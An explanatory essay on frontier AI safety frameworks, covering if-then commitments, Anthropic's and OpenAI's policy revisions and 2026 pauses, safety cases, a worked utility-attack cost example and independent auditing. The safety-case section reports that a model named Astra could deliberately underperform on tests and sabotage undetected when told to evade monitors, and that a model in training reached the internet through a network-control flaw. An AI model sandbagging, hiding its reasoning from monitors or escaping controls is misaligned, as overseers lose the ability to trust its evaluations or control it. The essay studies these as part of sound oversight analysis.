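Most safety frameworks consist of if-then commitments, a term popularised by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he gives the general form: if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay its work if they aren't ready. People who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what to do if it does. The commitment also places little burden on the developer until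 the condition is met.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a stricter version that pairs each measure of risk with a measure of how well the safeguards work. In the utility case, a developer might promise that if a model can reach the control systems in a test network, its safeguards must stop at least 95% (an invented figure) of testers' attempts to get its help doing so. A promise to "add appropriate safeguards" would be much easier to satisfy because it doesn't specify how well they must work.

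The weak point is timing. A company makes the promise when the danger is distant, but the condition is met when it has an impressive new model and competitors close behind. The company then has the most to lose by keeping the promise, and can usually rewrite it.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. OpenAI had changed its own rules a month earlier. According to Fortune, it dropped an earlier promise not to release any model that presented more than "medium" risk. (The old rule scored models with their safeguards in place, so it might not have blocked Astra.)

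Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. That may be true, but the company could have made the same argument in 2023, when it first made the pledge. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by the time of the change, had presented voluntary commitments as an early step towards rules that would bind everyone.

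A company has good reason to revise a safety commitment if it learns that a test was useless or that a protection doesn't work. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies have weakened some commitments without a change log or a clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which revisions are justified. One remedy is for the company to apply the old rule to its newest model and publish the result. If the old rule would have required a halt and the new one doesn't, readers can judge the company's reasons for the change.

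Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of each safety goal after the company completes or changes it. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an automated system that could match all the participants in its public reward programme at finding ways around its weapons filters. Anthropic reports completing it in October. The record makes a missed or weakened goal easy to spot, but Anthropic both sets the goals and judges whether it has met them.

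Legal penalties may not help much. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law while keeping its main policy. He takes this as a sign that companies can submit one document for the law and use another "for real".

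### Pauses and safety cases

Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through a flaw in its network controls. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

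On 30 November, nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. It also moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports the company is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and build systems that better protect its model weights. Anthropic says no particular incident prompted the delay.

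A company may pause without having promised to, and the pause can be short and limited to the work that caused concern. But the company can also restart whenever it chooses, and its rivals can't plan around a decision they don't know it will make. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a similar complaint from OpenAI. According to OpenAI, it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI now wants every developer to prove that its safeguards are adequate before a model passes each agreed limit, though it leaves open who would enforce this.

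In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead (Amodei, 2026). He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. As thezvi objects, he doesn't explain how the company would find that out, whereas an if-then commitment would have to specify what evidence would justify stopping.

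OpenAI is trying to supplement its thresholds with safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades. Under a threshold, the company adds protections once tests show danger or can't rule it out. A safety case requires it to argue that the work is safe before continuing, so missing evidence counts against going ahead.

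On 28 September OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. By November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

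Developers usually base a safety case on one of three arguments: that the model can't do the harm, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. OpenAI can't use the first for Astra's cyber abilities, since it has confirmed them. The second depends partly on monitoring the reasoning that the model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, which supports the third argument. But some of the evidence for that argument comes from tests, and a model that can underperform undetected may be able to behave well on a test for the wrong reasons.

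### What it costs to wait for a study

Suppose the developer in the utility case wants to delay its decision on the safeguard for three months to study how long utilities can cope with an outage. The study is sensible because the chance of keeping the service down is the most uncertain input. But the developer must still decide whether to leave the safeguard off in the meantime.

With the invented figures used so far, AI adds about $1 billion a year in expected losses, and the safeguard would prevent 60% of that at a cost of $0.4 billion a year. Over three months, it would prevent about $0.15 billion of expected losses and cost $0.1 billion. The developer would therefore lose about $0.05 billion by waiting, so it would do better to run the study with the safeguard on. The safeguard wouldn't spoil the study, because the study depends on repair crews and spare parts rather than on how often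 criminals use the model.

The study might show that the safeguard was unnecessary. If the chance of keeping the service down is 0.02 instead of 0.05, the developer will have wasted about $40 million over the three months. But if the chance is 0.10, leaving the safeguard off would have cost about $200 million more than it saved. The second mistake is five times as expensive, so the developer should wait only if it thinks 0.02 is more than five times as likely as 0.10.

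This assumes that the developer can switch the safeguard off again without further loss. If installing it also has a fixed cost that the developer can't recover, and 0.02 and 0.10 are equally likely, waiting becomes the better choice once that cost exceeds about $0.16 billion. Expensive, permanent safeguards therefore deserve more study beforehand than a filter does.

The three experts estimate this chance at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.25, and with the other figures held fixed, each estimate leads to a different decision. Below about 0.03, the safeguard isn't worth its cost. Between about 0.03 and 0.2, the developer should release the model with the safeguard. Above about 0.2, so much risk remains even with the safeguard that the developer should withhold the model and give up its $2 billion a year in benefits.

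### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Governments also have to decide how much evidence to wait for. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that scientific understanding and systematic analysis, rather than hype, should guide AI policy. A rule aimed at an imagined danger can burden useful work and may draw attention away from harms people are already suffering.

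Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had criticised earlier calls of this kind in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They argue that regulators who demand too much evidence before acting will systematically neglect some risks, because new or hard-to-measure harms leave less evidence than familiar ones. AI companies also control much of the information. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues fear that AI companies will do the same.

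The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to use policy to speed up the production of evidence rather than simply wait for it. They also accept that politics and institutions will shape policy whatever the science shows. Casper and colleagues call evidence irreplaceable and argue that the first aim of regulation should be to find and study risks. They list 15 goals for rules that would do this. Both would support making developers disclose more about their models and giving outside researchers better access.

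The remaining disagreement is about safeguards that restrict people before the evidence arrives. Casper and colleagues seem to be right about the less restrictive safeguards. Rules that require tests and incident reports produce the missing evidence, so it makes little sense to demand that evidence first. A high standard of proof is much easier to justify when a government wants to ban a kind of model or stop its training, because the losses are large and people may not be able to recover them. For safeguards between these two, the utility case shows that waiting can also do harm, so a regulator can't treat delay as the neutral choice.

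### Who checks the assessor

Readers tend to suspect developers of playing down danger, and developers often have reason to do so, because a lower rating means fewer safeguards and an earlier release. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The court has yet to test that claim.

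A developer can also gain by exaggerating the danger. A model described as too dangerous to release sounds powerful, which may attract investors and customers. Strict rules can burden smaller rivals or companies that publish their weights. A reputation for caution also helps with recruitment: Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose when it announced its pause in November, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Investors may have had several reasons, but the rise makes it harder to assume that caution always hurts a company financially.

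An alarming assessment therefore isn't necessarily more honest than a calm one. A company's actions are somewhat better evidence of what it believes. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which is a lot to use just for publicity. That suggests the company's concern is sincere, but its assessment could still be wrong.

OpenAI's procedure leaves decisions about safeguards to people who have a stake in them. Under its Preparedness Framework, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, other leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees both groups. In November the company gave four outside organisations what it calls "deep access". Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment (whether a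 model behaves as intended) and monitoring during the largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

Outside review works only if the reviewers can see the evidence and say what they find. According to thezvi, the companies haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic's redactions in METR's October report are an example. Thezvi also doubts audits will have any force until someone decides what a risk report must contain and who can reject a bad one. Reviewers need to choose some of the questions themselves, see the tests that went badly, and publish disagreements without the company's approval.

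Outsiders can also check the written rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers mostly at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore isn't due to immature science.

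The gap was widest in governance, where a company that copied the best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and most scored near zero for having a process to find risks they didn't already know about. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like a pause, and left it unclear who could veto a release.

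These scores measure what companies have promised on paper, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. The scoring also involves judgment, and it predates Anthropic's February revision. The rules themselves may be out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute said in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk.

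### A one-page record

An assessor can make this checking easier by summarizing each decision on one page that another person could dispute. The example uses the invented figures for the utility attack.

| Entry | Utility attack |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the model with the safeguard on. Study how long utilities can cope with an outage. |
| Main assumptions | Criminals using AI make 40 attempts a year. The safeguard removes 60% of the risk that AI adds. One severe attack in 100 is extreme. |
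| Weakest step | Keeping the service down. The estimate is 0.05, but experts' answers run from 0.01 to 0.25. |
| What would change the decision | Remove the safeguard if that chance is below 0.03. Withhold the model if it is above 0.2, or if testers regularly defeat the safeguard. |
| Main disagreement | One expert's estimate of 0.25 would justify withholding the model now. |
| Review date | In three months, or at once if criminals using a model reach a utility's control systems. |

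The assessor should fill in the fourth row before the study begins. It also helps to name the person who must act on the review date, since the date is easy to miss if nobody is responsible for it. Later versions should leave the old entries visible so that, if a severe attack happens, investigators can see whether the assessor had the wrong figures or had overlooked the route the criminals took.
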